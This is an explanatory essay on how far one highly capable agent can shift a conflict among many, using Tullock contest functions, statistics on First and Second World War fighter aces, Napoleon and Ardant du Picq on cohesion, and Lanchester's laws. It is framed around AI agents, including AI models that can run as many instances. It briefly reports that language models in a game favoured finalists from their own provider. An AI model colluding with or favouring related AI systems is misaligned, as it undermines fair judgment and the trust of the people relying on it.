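# How much one highly capable agent can change the outcome of a conflict among many

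## What does it mean for one agent to shift a contested outcome?

A contested outcome is a result that several parties with opposed aims are trying to determine. Examples include victory in a battle, first place in a seven-player strategy game, the terms of a treaty, and the order in which rival states or companies reach a new technology. The parties differ in ability, sometimes widely, and military historians, game theorists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked how much the most capable one affects the outcome.

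A common answer is that chance and coordination limit the influence of any individual expert. A superb swordsman can slip or be hit by a stray arrow, and ten ordinary soldiers who hold a line together can do things that he cannot. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It considers the "wonder-weapons" that forecasters imagine, including a cyberattack that fully disarms an opponent and a system that out-reasons human fighters and politicians. It grants that such weapons would bring a significant advantage, but argues that important constraints would still limit a state's ability to turn military capability into the political results it wants.

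On a weak reading, the claim is that one agent cannot make victory certain. On a strong reading, it is that one agent is rarely decisive, meaning that the result would usually have been the same with an ordinary agent in its place. Showing that the weak reading is true does not establish the strong one, though the two are easy to confuse. A favourite who wins 95 contests in 100 is not certain to win, yet most people would call that player decisive. The interesting disagreement is over the strong reading, and settling it requires a measure of how much an agent matters.

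### Shift and baseline share

The baseline share is each player's chance of winning when all n players are equal, or 1/n. It is 50% in a duel, 14.3% in a game of seven and 1% in a field of a hundred. The shift is how much the probability of an outcome changes when the agent replaces an average participant. If an exceptional player wins a third of its seven-player games against six average opponents, the shift is 33.3 minus 14.3, or 19 percentage points.

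That number is also a frequency if extra skill never makes the agent lose a contest that an average player would have won. A shift of 19 points then means that the agent's skill changed the winner in 19 contests out of 100, and "rarely decisive" means that the shift is small.

We compare the agent with a replacement to isolate the effect of its skill. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, defines a similar measure, the "counterfactual deviation", as the proportion by which one contestant's activity lowers another's chance of winning, compared with a contest in which the first contestant does nothing. This captures the effect of taking part, which even an average player has. If one of seven average players leaves a game, each of the other six goes from a 14.3% to a 16.7% chance of winning.

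### Fighter, commander, rival

An exceptional agent can enter a conflict as a fighter in a group, as the commander of a group, or as one rival among several. A fighter adds its own strength to the group's. A commander changes how effective the group is by deciding where its members go and when. A rival acts for itself, and all the other contestants would prefer it to lose. Evidence about one role transfers badly to another, so we can learn little about generals from a fighter pilot's record, and little about a seven-sided negotiation from the record of either.

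AI systems can take any of these roles. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that groups of AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. It also notes that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances, or running copies. "One agent" may therefore mean a single instance or many, and the two can shift an outcome by very different amounts.

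### A formula for winning chances

To turn strength into a probability, economists use a contest success function, a formula that takes the players' strengths and returns their chances of winning. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who wrote about competition for political favours. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe it as the workhorse of the economics of conflict. It reads:

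p_i = s_i^r / (s_1^r + s_2^r + ... + s_n^r)

Here p_i is the probability that player i wins, and s_i is that player's strength, which might be troops, money or skill, depending on the contest. The sum in the denominator runs over all n players, including i, so the probabilities add up to 1. The decisiveness exponent r sets how strongly a difference in strength affects the result. When all the strengths are equal, every player gets the baseline share whatever r is.

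Yu calls r the discrimination parameter. Hirshleifer calls it the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) and the decisiveness parameter in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). As r falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which strength has no effect. As r grows without limit, the strongest side becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper treats Lanchester's laws, two models of attrition from the early twentieth century, as this limiting case, because in them the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting effectiveness, is certain to win. When r is below 1, a player three times as strong as a rival has less than three times the rival's chance of winning, and when r is above 1, it has more than three times the chance. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which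 uses the formula to settle fights between neighbours in a simulated population, calls these two regimes "poor-rewarding" and "rich-rewarding".

The exponent r can be interpreted in terms of luck. Suppose that each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random number, and that the best performance wins. Jia and Skaperdas report that with more than two sides, this gives Tullock's formula if and only if the random numbers follow the inverse exponential distribution. A lower r means that luck varies more, so differences in strength matter less. They also describe a model by two other economists, Fu and Lu, in which each contestant makes a number of independent attempts and only the best one counts. If a contestant of strength s makes s^r attempts, its chance of winning is its share of all the attempts. At r = 3, an agent of strength 3 makes 27 attempts and six rivals of strength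 1 make one each, so the agent has a 27 in 33 chance of winning.

### The same agent in three contests

An agent with strength 3 facing six rivals of strength 1 has a better chance of winning as r increases. The baseline share is 14.3% for every value of r. At r = 0.5, the agent's strength counts as the square root of 3, about 1.73, so its chance is 1.73 / 7.73, or 22%. At r = 1, its chance is 3 / 9, or 33%. At r = 3, it is 27 / 33, or 82%.

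| Decisiveness exponent r | Agent wins | Each rival wins | Shift, in percentage points | Strength the agent would need to win half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 8.1 | 36 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 11.1% | 19.0 | 6 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 3.0% | 67.5 | 1.8 |

The agent is identical in all three rows. In the noisiest contest, its skill changes the winner about 8 times in 100, and the strong reading looks right. In the most decisive contest, it does so about 68 times in 100, and the strong reading is plainly false. The last column shows that to win half the time, the agent must be 36 times as strong as each rival in one contest and less than twice as strong in another. The agent's effect on the outcome therefore depends on the contest as well as on its skill. The weak reading holds in every row, because p_i stays below 1 whenever r is finite and at least one opponent has positive strength.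 Because it holds so generally, it tells us little.

The shift also depends on the number of rivals. Against 99 opponents of strength 1 at r = 1, the agent wins 2.9% of the time, which is nearly three times its baseline share but a shift of less than 2 percentage points. Two accurate descriptions of this agent can therefore sound very different if one gives the multiple and the other gives the shift.

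Besides r, chance can enter the formula through a constant added to each player's term. Yu discusses versions of this kind, in which even a player who does nothing may win. If everyone receives the same constant, it works as pure luck. With 5 added to each term at r = 1, the agent's chance of winning drops from 33% to 18%. If the constants differ, they are headstarts, which might represent incumbency or a favoured position. If one of the six rivals has a headstart of 6, the agent's chance drops from 33% to 20%, even though its skill hasn't changed.

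All of these figures are for a single contest. If the winner of one round starts the next with more resources, small advantages can accumulate. Hirshleifer concluded in a 2000 paper that one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low.

### Where the strengths come from

People often rank players from their results with the Plackett-Luce model, in which a player's chance of coming first is their skill divided by the sum of the skills of everyone in the game. This is Tullock's formula with r = 1. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses it to rank language models that play a seven-player game of persuasion and elimination.

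Murphy infers the skills in these rankings from who won, so they already include the effect of the game's decisiveness. If a player is three times as capable as the rest by some independent measure, and the game has r = 3, the player's estimated skill would be 27. A Plackett-Luce skill therefore describes how often a player wins that game, not how much more capable the player is in general. Estimating r requires a measure of strength that doesn't depend on who won.

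Few people have tried this for war, and Jia and Skaperdas found only a small empirical literature. Much of it relies on one collection of battles, for which military historians scored qualities such as leadership and morale while knowing who had won, though Jia and Skaperdas cite some evidence that the resulting hindsight bias is not severe. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, analysed battles from 1600 to 1973 and, as Jia and Skaperdas summarise the result, found that superior numbers remained important throughout, alongside leadership, morale and surprise. An army's s therefore combines many factors, and one person's skill is at most one of them.

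The form of the formula is itself somewhat uncertain. Tullock's version depends on the ratio of strengths. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper compares it with a version that depends on the difference, which replaces s^r with e^(k·s), where k plays the role of the exponent r. He expects the ratio form to suit idealised fights with full information on a featureless battlefield, and the difference form to suit fights with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Suppose that every player, including the exceptional agent, gains 10 units of strength from new equipment. In the ratio form with r = 1, the agent's chance of winning falls from 33% to 16%, because 13 against each rival's 11 is a slim advantage. In the difference form with k = 1, its chance is 55% before and after. Whether better tools for everyone reduce the agent's advantage therefore depends on which form is more accurate. Jia and Skaperdas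 cite one study in which the ratio form fits seventeenth-century European battles, but they also report that in other fields the two forms have been practically impossible to tell apart with data.

### Groups, and what the formula leaves out

The formula also applies to groups if each group counts as one contestant with one strength. If two armies each have 100 soldiers of strength 1, and one army replaces a soldier with a fighter of strength 3, the total strengths are 102 and 100. The fighter's army then wins 50.5% of the time at r = 1 and 51.5% at r = 3. In a skirmish of five against five, the same fighter raises those chances to 58% and 73%. A commander who instead makes each of 100 soldiers 20% more effective raises the army's strength to 120 against 100, which gives it a 55% chance of winning at r = 1 and 63% at r = 3. These strengths are invented, but the examples show why fighters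 and commanders need separate treatment, because a fighter's contribution shrinks as the group grows, while a commander's can grow with it.

They also assume that strengths inside a group add up, which may not be true. The formula has no term for teamwork, so a hundred soldiers who get in one another's way have the same s as a hundred who cover one another. Better equipment doesn't guarantee better coordination either. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, observes that over the past half-century military organisations have become both more dependent on information systems and more troubled by coordination problems.

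The formula also takes effort as given, although people choose how hard to fight. In one of Hirshleifer's 1989 examples, which uses the difference form, two sides are equally effective, but one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units of effort, the second side's best reply is to commit none, and the first wins 93% of the prize. Someone who saw only the result might attribute it to superior ability.

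The largest omission is the rivals' relations with one another. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived this family of formulas from a handful of axioms. Under the key axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, how any two contestants fare against each other depends only on those two. In the example at r = 1, the agent is three times as likely to win as any given rival, however many others are present and whatever they think of it. But real third parties take sides, as they do on a small scale in *Agent Island*, where the eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy found that a model was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if both came from the same provider. Murphy concedes that this calls the scoring model into question, because a player's strength may depend on who else is in the game.

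Under the formula, extra strength can never hurt the player who has it, but it can once rivals are able to combine against the strongest. If the six rivals in the example merged into a single side of strength 6, the agent's chance at r = 3 would fall from 82% to 11%, less than its baseline share as one of seven equals.

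## How much of an exceptional fighter's record is luck?

A long run of wins can come from skill, luck, or having had many fights, and the number of wins alone doesn't show which. Hunter's *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* quotes an anecdote from the Manhattan Project that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming used to illustrate the problem. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves how many generals were great. Groves said about three in a hundred, and that any general who had won five major battles in a row qualified. Fermi credited "mathematical probability, not genius." Opposing forces were roughly equal in most theatres, he said, so a general had one chance in two of winning a battle and one in 32, or about 3%, of winning five in a row.

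Deming credited this to the military historian John Keegan and repeated it only as "a story". Even if the exchange took place, Fermi's calculation doesn't rule out skill. Suppose that half of all generals win 60% of their battles and the other half win 40%. Then 4.4% of them would win five in a row, a figure hard to distinguish from Groves's rough estimate, but 88% of those winners would come from the better half. To separate skill from luck, we need the records of many individuals, including those who lost. Air forces kept such records for fighter pilots.

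### Richthofen's 80 victories

*Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, applies Fermi's reasoning to the German fighter pilots of the First World War. An ace is a pilot with at least five victories, and the highest scorer of that war, Manfred von Richthofen, had 80. The fights in the German records were nothing like coin tosses, so the tiny chance of winning 80 tosses in a row, about 1 in 10^24, does not rule out luck as an explanation for his record.

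The records list 2,894 pilots and 6,759 credited victories. In principle, a German pilot got credit only if he destroyed an enemy aircraft or forced it down on German territory, where its crew was captured. By the same standard, Simkin and Roychowdhury counted 810 defeats: 618 pilots killed in action, 52 who later died of their wounds and 140 taken prisoner. Victories therefore outnumbered defeats by more than eight to one. Possible reasons include generous scoring, poorly armed opponents and better German pilots. The Germans also fought mostly behind their own lines, where a pilot could land without being captured. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that we can compare German pilots with one another without knowing which reason is correct.

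They call a fight that ended in a credited victory or a defeat a "recorded engagement". The average defeat rate, d, is then:

d = 810 / (6,759 + 810) = 0.107

If every pilot had this rate, the chance of winning 80 recorded engagements in a row would be 0.893^80, or about 1 in 8,500. Among 2,894 pilots, there would be a 29% chance that at least one would do it. On these assumptions, a pilot could reach a score like Richthofen's without special skill.

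The 29% is an overestimate, however, because it assumes that all 2,894 pilots kept fighting until they lost. Together they would then have won about 24,000 victories, more than three times the actual number. Most pilots left the records undefeated, and over 800 never scored and were never wounded or shot down. Only 810 fought until they lost, and the chance that one of 810 pilots would reach 80 victories is 9%. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as a defeat. Simkin and Roychowdhury leave out 431 pilots who survived their wounds, because the German rules would not have counted them as victories for the other side. Including them raises d to 0.155 and lowers the 29% to 0.4%.

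### The falling defeat rate

In the records, pilots lost much less often in their tenth engagement than in their first. If all pilots had the same defeat rate, they would lose both equally often.

| Recorded engagement | Defeats | Victories | Defeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 434 | 1,327 | 25% |
| 2nd | 138 | 858 | 14% |
| 3rd | 70 | 606 | 10% |
| 4th | 30 | 486 | 6% |
| 5th | 30 | 392 | 7% |
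| 6th to 10th | 51 | 1,218 | 4% |
| 11th to 20th | 34 | 1,077 | 3% |

Pilots may have learned from experience, but the defeat rate would fall even if nobody improved, because weaker pilots drop out sooner. If 100 pilots each have a 40% chance of defeat in any engagement and another 100 have a 3% chance, the group can expect to lose 43 of its 200 members, or 21.5%, in the first engagement. After five engagements, about 8 of the weaker pilots and 86 of the stronger ones remain, and the group's defeat rate is 6%. Simkin and Roychowdhury believe that both learning and selection were at work and that nobody can determine how much each contributed. For their main calculation, they assume that each pilot's defeat rate was fixed.

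Under that assumption, a pilot with defeat rate d survives n engagements with probability (1 − d)^n. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked for the spread of defeat rates among pilots that best explains how many stopped or lost at each score. Many spreads fit almost equally well, so they also favoured high entropy, which in effect means a smooth spread over an irregular one. They could then estimate any pilot's defeat rate from his record and how common each rate was in the population. Richthofen had 80 wins and then a defeat, so his most likely rate is 2.5%. About 27% of pilots had a rate that low or lower. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that he was probably in the top quarter or so of German fighter pilots, and "no more special than that".

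### How good is a pilot with a 2.5% defeat rate?

A 2.5% defeat rate is very low, even though the conclusion makes Richthofen sound ordinary. A pilot with defeat rate d can expect (1 − d)/d victories before his first defeat. At 2.5%, that is 39 victories, while at the average rate of 10.7% it is about 8. The average understates the typical pilot's defeat rate, because it is taken over engagements, and pilots who survived for a long time had many more of them. The defeat rate in a first engagement was 25%, and a pilot who stayed at that level could expect only 3 victories.

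The difference is larger still for extreme scores. A pilot with a 2.5% defeat rate has a 13% chance of winning 80 engagements in a row, more than a thousand times the chance of a pilot with a 10.7% rate. Reaching 80 therefore took a great deal of luck, but was very unlikely without skill as well.

If 27% of the pilots were at least this good, there were about 780 of them. Had they all fought until they lost, about 13% of them, or roughly 100, would have reached 80 victories, but only Richthofen did. Luck in combat can't explain this gap, because the 13% already accounts for luck. Most of the others must have had far fewer engagements. Only 178 German pilots won ten or more victories, and many good ones probably joined late, flew in quiet sectors or survived the war with modest scores.

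The model takes the number of engagements as given and doesn't explain why some pilots had so many. Opportunity is surely part of the reason, but finding the enemy and getting into a position to attack are also skills. If one pilot shoots down opponents twice as fast as another and runs the same risk in each engagement, the model rates them as equals.

Simkin and Roychowdhury describe their estimate of Richthofen's uniqueness as an upper bound, because allowing for learning would leave less variation in innate ability. This is a fair point about talent, but an exceptional fighter's effect on a battle is the same whether the skill was innate or learned.

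### Unreliable scores

Victory counts are doubtful. British rules gave full credit for "moral" victories, such as driving an enemy down out of control, and three British pilots who shot down one German plane together could each add a victory to their scores. German rules allowed neither, but Simkin and Roychowdhury cite historians who found cases in which German pilots received credit for three aircraft when the Allies had lost only one or two. The problem persisted in the Second World War. *Trends in Air to Air Combat*, a report from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, notes that British fighter pilots claimed 499 German aircraft in May 1940. German documents show 299 losses to enemy action that month, including those the French inflicted.

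The argument from luck still holds if everyone exaggerates equally. If German scores in the First World War were inflated by the same factor as these British claims, there were about 4,050 real victories, the defeat rate was 16.7%, and Richthofen's real score was 48. The chance that some pilot would reach 48 by luck alone is then 37%, a little higher than the original 29%.

Exaggeration is a bigger problem when it favors some pilots over others. When two German pilots claimed the same aircraft, the higher-ranking or higher-scoring one sometimes got the credit. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe two cases in which a sergeant-major lost such a dispute to a lieutenant. If this happened often, it alone could create aces, because each credited victory would make the next one easier to get. Simkin and Roychowdhury found no evidence that it was widespread and left it out of their model.

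### A skilled minority

Four decades earlier, Weiss (1966) had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from a similar curve. In *Systems Analysis Problems of Limited War*, he looked at "decisive combats", in which a pilot either died or scored a victory. He had usable figures for early combats from only three groups: Richthofen's own wing, American pilots who flew with the French in the First World War, and a German wing of the Second World War. The risk of death fell by a factor of about twenty over the first five decisive combats and settled near 2%. Weiss thought nobody could learn that fast, so he attributed the fall to the survival of the fittest.

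From this, he inferred a U-shaped distribution of skill, with many pilots very likely to die in an early combat, a small group very hard to kill, and few in between. At a risk of 1% to 2% per combat, an ace could expect 50 to 100 kills before someone shot him down, so scores in the hundreds no longer looked surprising. Weiss concluded that a few dozen such pilots would be decisive in a force of hundreds or thousands.

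*Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning* (Millikam and Frick, 1970) reviewed this work for the US Air Force and found its reasoning circular. Weiss had calculated the U-shape by assuming that pilots didn't improve, so the shape can't serve as evidence for that assumption. Data from the Korean War didn't settle whether pilots improve either. The ratio of enemy to American aircraft destroyed rose from 3 to 1 in the summer of 1951 to 16 to 1 in July 1953, but American pilots may have been learning, the weaker ones may have been dying, or the enemy's pilots may have been getting worse. Millikam and Frick suggested controlled simulations, in which a pilot who loses stays alive and researchers can see whether he improves. The same criticism applies to the fixed defeat rates in *Theory of aces*, although the paper says openly that it neglects learning.

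The two conclusions can both be right if several hundred German pilots were far better than average, and luck and opportunity determined which one became the most famous. Weiss compares a skilled minority with everyone else and finds a huge difference, while Simkin and Roychowdhury find little difference between the most famous member of that minority and the rest of it. However, Weiss's three groups are too small and unusual to establish the size of the minority, which could be anywhere from a few dozen men to a quarter of the force.

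### Aces of the Second World War

For *Killer Incentives*, Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022) collected a much larger set of records, with monthly data on 5,081 German day-fighter pilots of the Second World War who had about 55,000 confirmed victories in total. The top 1% of pilots accounted for 15% of the victories and the top 5% for 43%. The true concentration was even higher, because the data include only pilots who claimed at least one victory, and most pilots never did. Ager and colleagues accept that luck played a large role, but write that differences in skill are necessary to explain the inequality, citing *Theory of aces* in support.

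The pilots in the data averaged 10.8 victories. By a rough calculation from that average, if they had all faced the same constant risk of defeat in each engagement and had fought until they lost, the top 1% would have had about 5% of the victories and the top 5% about 19%. The actual shares are more than twice as large, so the pilots must have differed in skill, exposure or both.

Unequal exposure could have produced some of the excess, though. German pilots shot down 27 aircraft for each pilot they lost on the Eastern Front, but only 7 in the West. Ager and colleagues found no evidence that the better graduates went to elite squadrons, and they describe the assignment of new pilots to units as largely random, so most of the difference between the fronts probably reflects the strength of the opposition. A pilot's posting could thus change his apparent skill by a factor of almost four, not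 much less than the ratio between Richthofen's expected 39 victories and the average pilot's 8.

Career length also affects a pilot's record. The German pilot Erich Hartmann, the highest scorer in history, had 352 confirmed victories. Ager and colleagues attribute the lead of German aces over Allied ones largely to the German practice of keeping pilots in combat until they died or could no longer fly, while Allied pilots rotated out after a set tour. The American ace Richard Bong scored his fortieth victory in December 1944. His general then permanently withdrew him from combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Missing Aces*, so we can't tell from Bong's total how many victories he would have scored if he had kept flying.

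Effort also varied, and it could change quickly. Ager and colleagues found that when the German armed forces' daily bulletin praised a pilot by name, his former squadron mates began to score more victories and to die more often. In the flight logbooks of 14 of these former comrades, combat missions rose from under 60% of all flights to about 70%. The pilots were looking for more fights and taking greater risks, since their skill had presumably not improved within a month.

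This reaction also gives some evidence about skill, because it shows how different pilots' results changed when they tried harder. Ager and colleagues ranked pilots by their earlier scoring rates. In the top 20%, victories rose by about 1.0 a month, and any increase in deaths was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among the other 80%, victories rose by only 0.23 a month, while the risk of leaving the data, usually by dying, became 2.6 times as high. The better pilots' advantage is less clear than these figures suggest. The top group started from a much higher scoring rate, so the proportional rise in victories was similar in both groups, at a little under half. The estimates for deaths are also too imprecise to show that the two groups differed. And since the ranking uses past victories, the top group includes pilots who had scored well only because they were in the right place.

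### Repeated fights and final losses

Eighty victories in the air are a different kind of record from eighty at chess, because a pilot who loses may be killed, while a chess player can play again. Whether repetition helps a skilled contestant depends on the consequences of losing.

A player who has a 55% chance of winning each game against a given opponent wins a best-of-101 series about 84% of the time. The player needs at least 51 wins and is expected to get 55.6, with a standard deviation of 5, so the player loses the series only if the results fall about one standard deviation or more below expectation. The player's advantage over an even chance is only 5 percentage points in one game, but 34 in the series. For these two players, the long series has the same effect as multiplying the decisiveness exponent by about eight.

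A fighter who wins 97.5% of the time but dies at the first loss has a 13% chance (0.975^80) of surviving 80 fights, despite having a far greater edge than the 55% player. An even chance of surviving that long would require a risk of losing of less than 0.9% per fight. Repetition still separates strong fighters from weak ones, as the thousandfold advantage over an average pilot shows, but the strong ones also die, just more slowly. The few who remain look invincible, although their risk in the next fight is the same as before.

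Real air combat lay somewhere between these two cases. Weiss mentions reports that some German aces of the Second World War survived being shot down six times or more. He also built a simple model of recoverable losses, in which a tenth of new pilots are "hawks", who always beat the remaining "doves" and have an even chance against enemy hawks. One side rescues its downed pilots, sends those with at least one victory back into combat, and gives the rest other duties. If 80% of pilots survive the loss of their aircraft and the side rescues them all, its effectiveness triples. The exact multiple means little, because the model assumes a very large difference in skill by having hawks never lose to doves. But the mechanism is sound, because a force that can recover from losses can keep its best fighters even after they are shot down.

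The German air service lost an average of one pilot for every 8 victories, so it would normally have lost about ten pilots in winning 80. If Richthofen's 80 victories were all real and his defeat rate was as low as they suggest, then by this measure he achieved as much as ten average pilots in a force of 2,894, and his victories made up 1.2% of the German total.

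## When do numbers and coordination outweigh individual prowess?

We can add up pilots' victories because each pilot's score is largely his own. Soldiers on the ground stand close enough to protect or obstruct one another, so the army with the better fighters may still be the worse army. Napoleon believed he had seen this in Egypt, which he invaded in 1798. His cavalry there fought the Mamluks, a military caste that bought boys, trained them as horsemen and had dominated the country for more than five centuries. Friedrich Engels, in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), quotes Napoleon's comparison of the two:

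| Mamluks | French cavalry | Result, according to Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Mamluks have the advantage |
| 100 | 100 | Even |
| 300 | 300 | French usually win |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | French always win |

A Mamluk is worth at least one and a half Frenchmen in the smallest fight, but a Frenchman is worth more than one and a half Mamluks in the largest. Numbers alone can't explain this reversal, because the French win with fewer men in the last row. Engels attributes it to discipline. Closed order and planned manoeuvre have no effect until a detachment reaches a certain size, but above that size they can outweigh better horses and better riders who are at least as brave.

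The table is a commander's maxim, not a measurement. The numbers are round, Napoleon doesn't tie them to particular fights, and he had a motive to praise his own army's discipline. Engels wanted to illustrate Hegel's principle that a change in quantity can become a change in quality, so he had no reason to question the numbers.

Better-documented fighting in Egypt also suggests that coordination can outweigh individual prowess. At the Battle of the Pyramids on 21 July 1798, according to the Musée de l'Armée in Paris, Napoleon met 6,000 Mamluk horsemen with infantry squares, closed formations that had three ranks of armed men on each side and could face an enemy in every direction. *Mamelukes in Paris* (Grigsby, 1996) quotes a French description of the Mamluks throwing themselves at such squares as if "against granite", and another French writer's complaint that "their combats are duels".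 However, the battle doesn't confirm Napoleon's figures for cavalry against cavalry, because it set infantry with muskets against cavalry. The descriptions also come from the winning side.

### Four men and a lion

Ardant du Picq, a French colonel who died in the war of 1870, thought that Napoleon's remark contained almost everything there was to know about morale in battle (*Battle Studies*, 1880). His own version was that four brave men who don't know each other won't dare to attack a lion, but four less brave men who know each other well, and trust each other to help, will attack it resolutely.

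Ardant du Picq argued that fear makes a soldier hesitate when he doubts that the others will support him, because he knows he can't do the job alone. The attack then fails. To prevent this, Ardant du Picq wanted units to keep the same men together in peace and war. Each man would then trust his comrades and also fear their reproaches if he ran.

Some of Ardant du Picq's best evidence concerns when ancient soldiers died. At Pharsalus in 48 BC, Caesar's 22,000 infantry fought Pompey's 45,000 for several hours. Caesar reported only about 200 dead of his own, and Ardant du Picq infers that Pompey's infantry, with similar arms and courage, lost no more than that while their line held. Then about 2,000 of Caesar's men drove off the enemy cavalry and appeared behind Pompey's troops. Pompey's army broke, and 12,000 of his men died between the battlefield and their camp.

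On these figures, Pompey's infantry lost less than 1% of its men in the fighting and more than a quarter while fleeing. A superb swordsman who killed ten men before the collapse would have added about 5% to their losses up to that point, and probably wouldn't have caused the collapse. But the figures are Caesar's, and victorious generals tend to understate their own losses. The example also doesn't separate the effect of trust from that of position, since even close comrades may run when an enemy appears behind them.

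Other evidence for the importance of trust is suggestive but weak. The American general S.L.A. Marshall concluded that solidarity among four or five men holds a unit together in combat, but *Michael Taylor on John Keegan's The Face of Battle* (2023) warns that critics have strongly challenged both Marshall's methods and his conclusions. Cohesion can also come from sources other than drill. ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series on a military history blog, notes that most societies relied on bonds that existed before the war, as when Greek infantrymen stood in line beside relatives and neighbours. We therefore can't judge how far Mamluks trusted one another from their armies' lack of French drill.

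### Exceptional soldiers in small units

One person has the best chance of changing a fight when few others are in it. Ardant du Picq describes the Combat of the Thirty, a prearranged fight in 1351 between Breton and English knights and their men. When both sides stopped to rest, 25 Bretons faced 30 English. A Breton named Montauban then broke into the English formation alone, against the rules, and threw it into disorder. The Bretons won, losing four men to the English side's eight. Ardant du Picq believes that the fight would have ended in mutual exhaustion without Montauban, but that Montauban would have died if the other Bretons hadn't taken advantage of the disorder.

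If the story is accurate, one man changed the result, but only with 24 others ready to follow up. We should be careful with such stories, though, because people are more likely to record a reckless charge that works than one that ends in a quick death.

Systematic data might avoid this problem. *David Rowland's The Stress of Battle* (History of Wargaming Project, 2019) presents one attempt, a book in which the British analyst uses statistics to quantify human performance in battle. Such work can relate gallantry to the effectiveness of weapons by comparing the losses inflicted by decorated soldiers with those inflicted by others using the same equipment. But armies usually award medals to people whose actions succeeded in front of witnesses, so researchers can mistake luck for skill.

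Suppose that every anti-tank gun crew is equally good and destroys an average of two tanks, with chance variation that follows a Poisson distribution. About 5% of crews will destroy five or more. If those crews receive the medals, they will average 5.4 tanks each, against 1.8 for the rest, and will look three times as effective purely by luck. To show a real difference in skill, an analyst would have to check whether decorated soldiers also do better in later fights, or identify the exceptional ones before the fighting starts.

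### Lanchester's laws

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how numbers and individual effectiveness combine. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on the two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which a single fighter on each side puts opponents out of action.

Lanchester's linear law describes a series of duels. If only w men from each side can reach the enemy at once, side A loses b·w men a minute and side B loses a·w. The ratio of losses is always b to a, whatever the size of the armies. Side A therefore outlasts side B if

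a·A > b·B

Ardant du Picq had described this situation decades earlier. He asked how the 36,000 men of Hannibal's army could slaughter the 70,000 Romans they surrounded at Cannae in 216 BC, when the number actually fighting was the same on each side. He pointed out that troops in a melee cannot direct converging fire into a mass of men, as troops with guns can. Du Picq again attributed the slaughter to fear, which spread through the Roman ranks until the men stopped defending themselves.

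The square law applies when everyone can strike at everyone else, as with rifles on open ground. Side A then loses b·B men a minute and side B loses a·A. As the numbers fall, the quantity a·A² − b·B² stays constant, because its rate of change is

2a·A·(−b·B) − 2b·B·(−a·A) = 0

If the quantity is positive at the start, it is positive at the end, which is possible only if side A still has men when side B has none. Side A therefore wins if

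a·A² > b·B²

Under Lanchester's square law, increasing a side's numbers by a given percentage helps it more than increasing its fighters' killing skill by the same percentage. An additional fighter adds to the damage the side does and also gives the enemy another target, while extra killing skill only adds to the damage.

For a lone fighter against n opponents, A is 1 and B is n. To match them, he must be n times as effective as each opponent under the linear law and n² times as effective under the square law. Against five opponents, he must be 5 times as effective if they come one at a time and 25 times as effective if they all strike at once. Against ten, the figures are 10 and 100.

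The square law also reduces what an exceptional fighter adds to an army. Suppose that one soldier in a hundred kills ten times as fast as the others but is no harder to kill. The army then kills 9% faster. In a series of duels, that is worth nine extra soldiers per hundred, but under the square law it is worth only about four, because the square root of 1.09 is 1.044.

### The lone fighter's chances

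Lanchester's laws treat armies as quantities that shrink smoothly, but a single fighter is either in action or out of it. The laws also predict the winner without giving a probability, so they don't account for luck. Treating a and b as chances per minute fixes both problems.

While k opponents remain, the lone fighter puts one out of action at rate a, and together they put him out of action at rate k·b. The chance that he succeeds first is a / (a + k·b). To win, he must succeed against n opponents, then n − 1, and so on down to the last:

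P(win) = a/(a + n·b) × a/(a + (n−1)·b) × ... × a/(a + b)

If they come one at a time, every term is a/(a + b), so his chance of winning is that fraction to the power n. The results for five opponents are:

| Lone fighter's effectiveness (a/b) | Wins against five in succession | Wins against five at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 62% | 28% |
| 25 | 82% | 57% |

Lanchester's thresholds are roughly right. The linear law predicts a draw when the fighter is five times as effective as each of his five opponents, and at that level he wins 40% of his fights if they come one at a time. The square law predicts a draw at 25 times, where he wins 57% of his fights against all five at once. But his chances rise gradually with effectiveness, so he sometimes wins even when he is well below the threshold.

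An average fighter almost never beats five opponents at once, so at 25 times the effectiveness nearly all of the 57% is a shift due to skill. Five-to-one odds therefore don't rule out a decisive individual. They do require an enormous advantage, and it grows quickly with the number of opponents:

| Number of opponents | Advantage needed for an even chance, in succession | Advantage needed for an even chance, at once |
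|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 5 | 6.7 times | 20 times |
| 10 | 14 times | 76 times |
| 50 | 72 times | 1,820 times |

In the First World War, Richthofen's expected number of victories before a defeat was an estimated five times that of the average German fighter pilot. A fighter with that advantage would beat five average opponents at once about one time in ten and would have essentially no chance against fifty. An even chance against fifty would require an advantage of about 1,820 to 1, and it is hard to imagine training that would give anyone that. An AI model that runs as many instances is different because it can have numbers on its side too.

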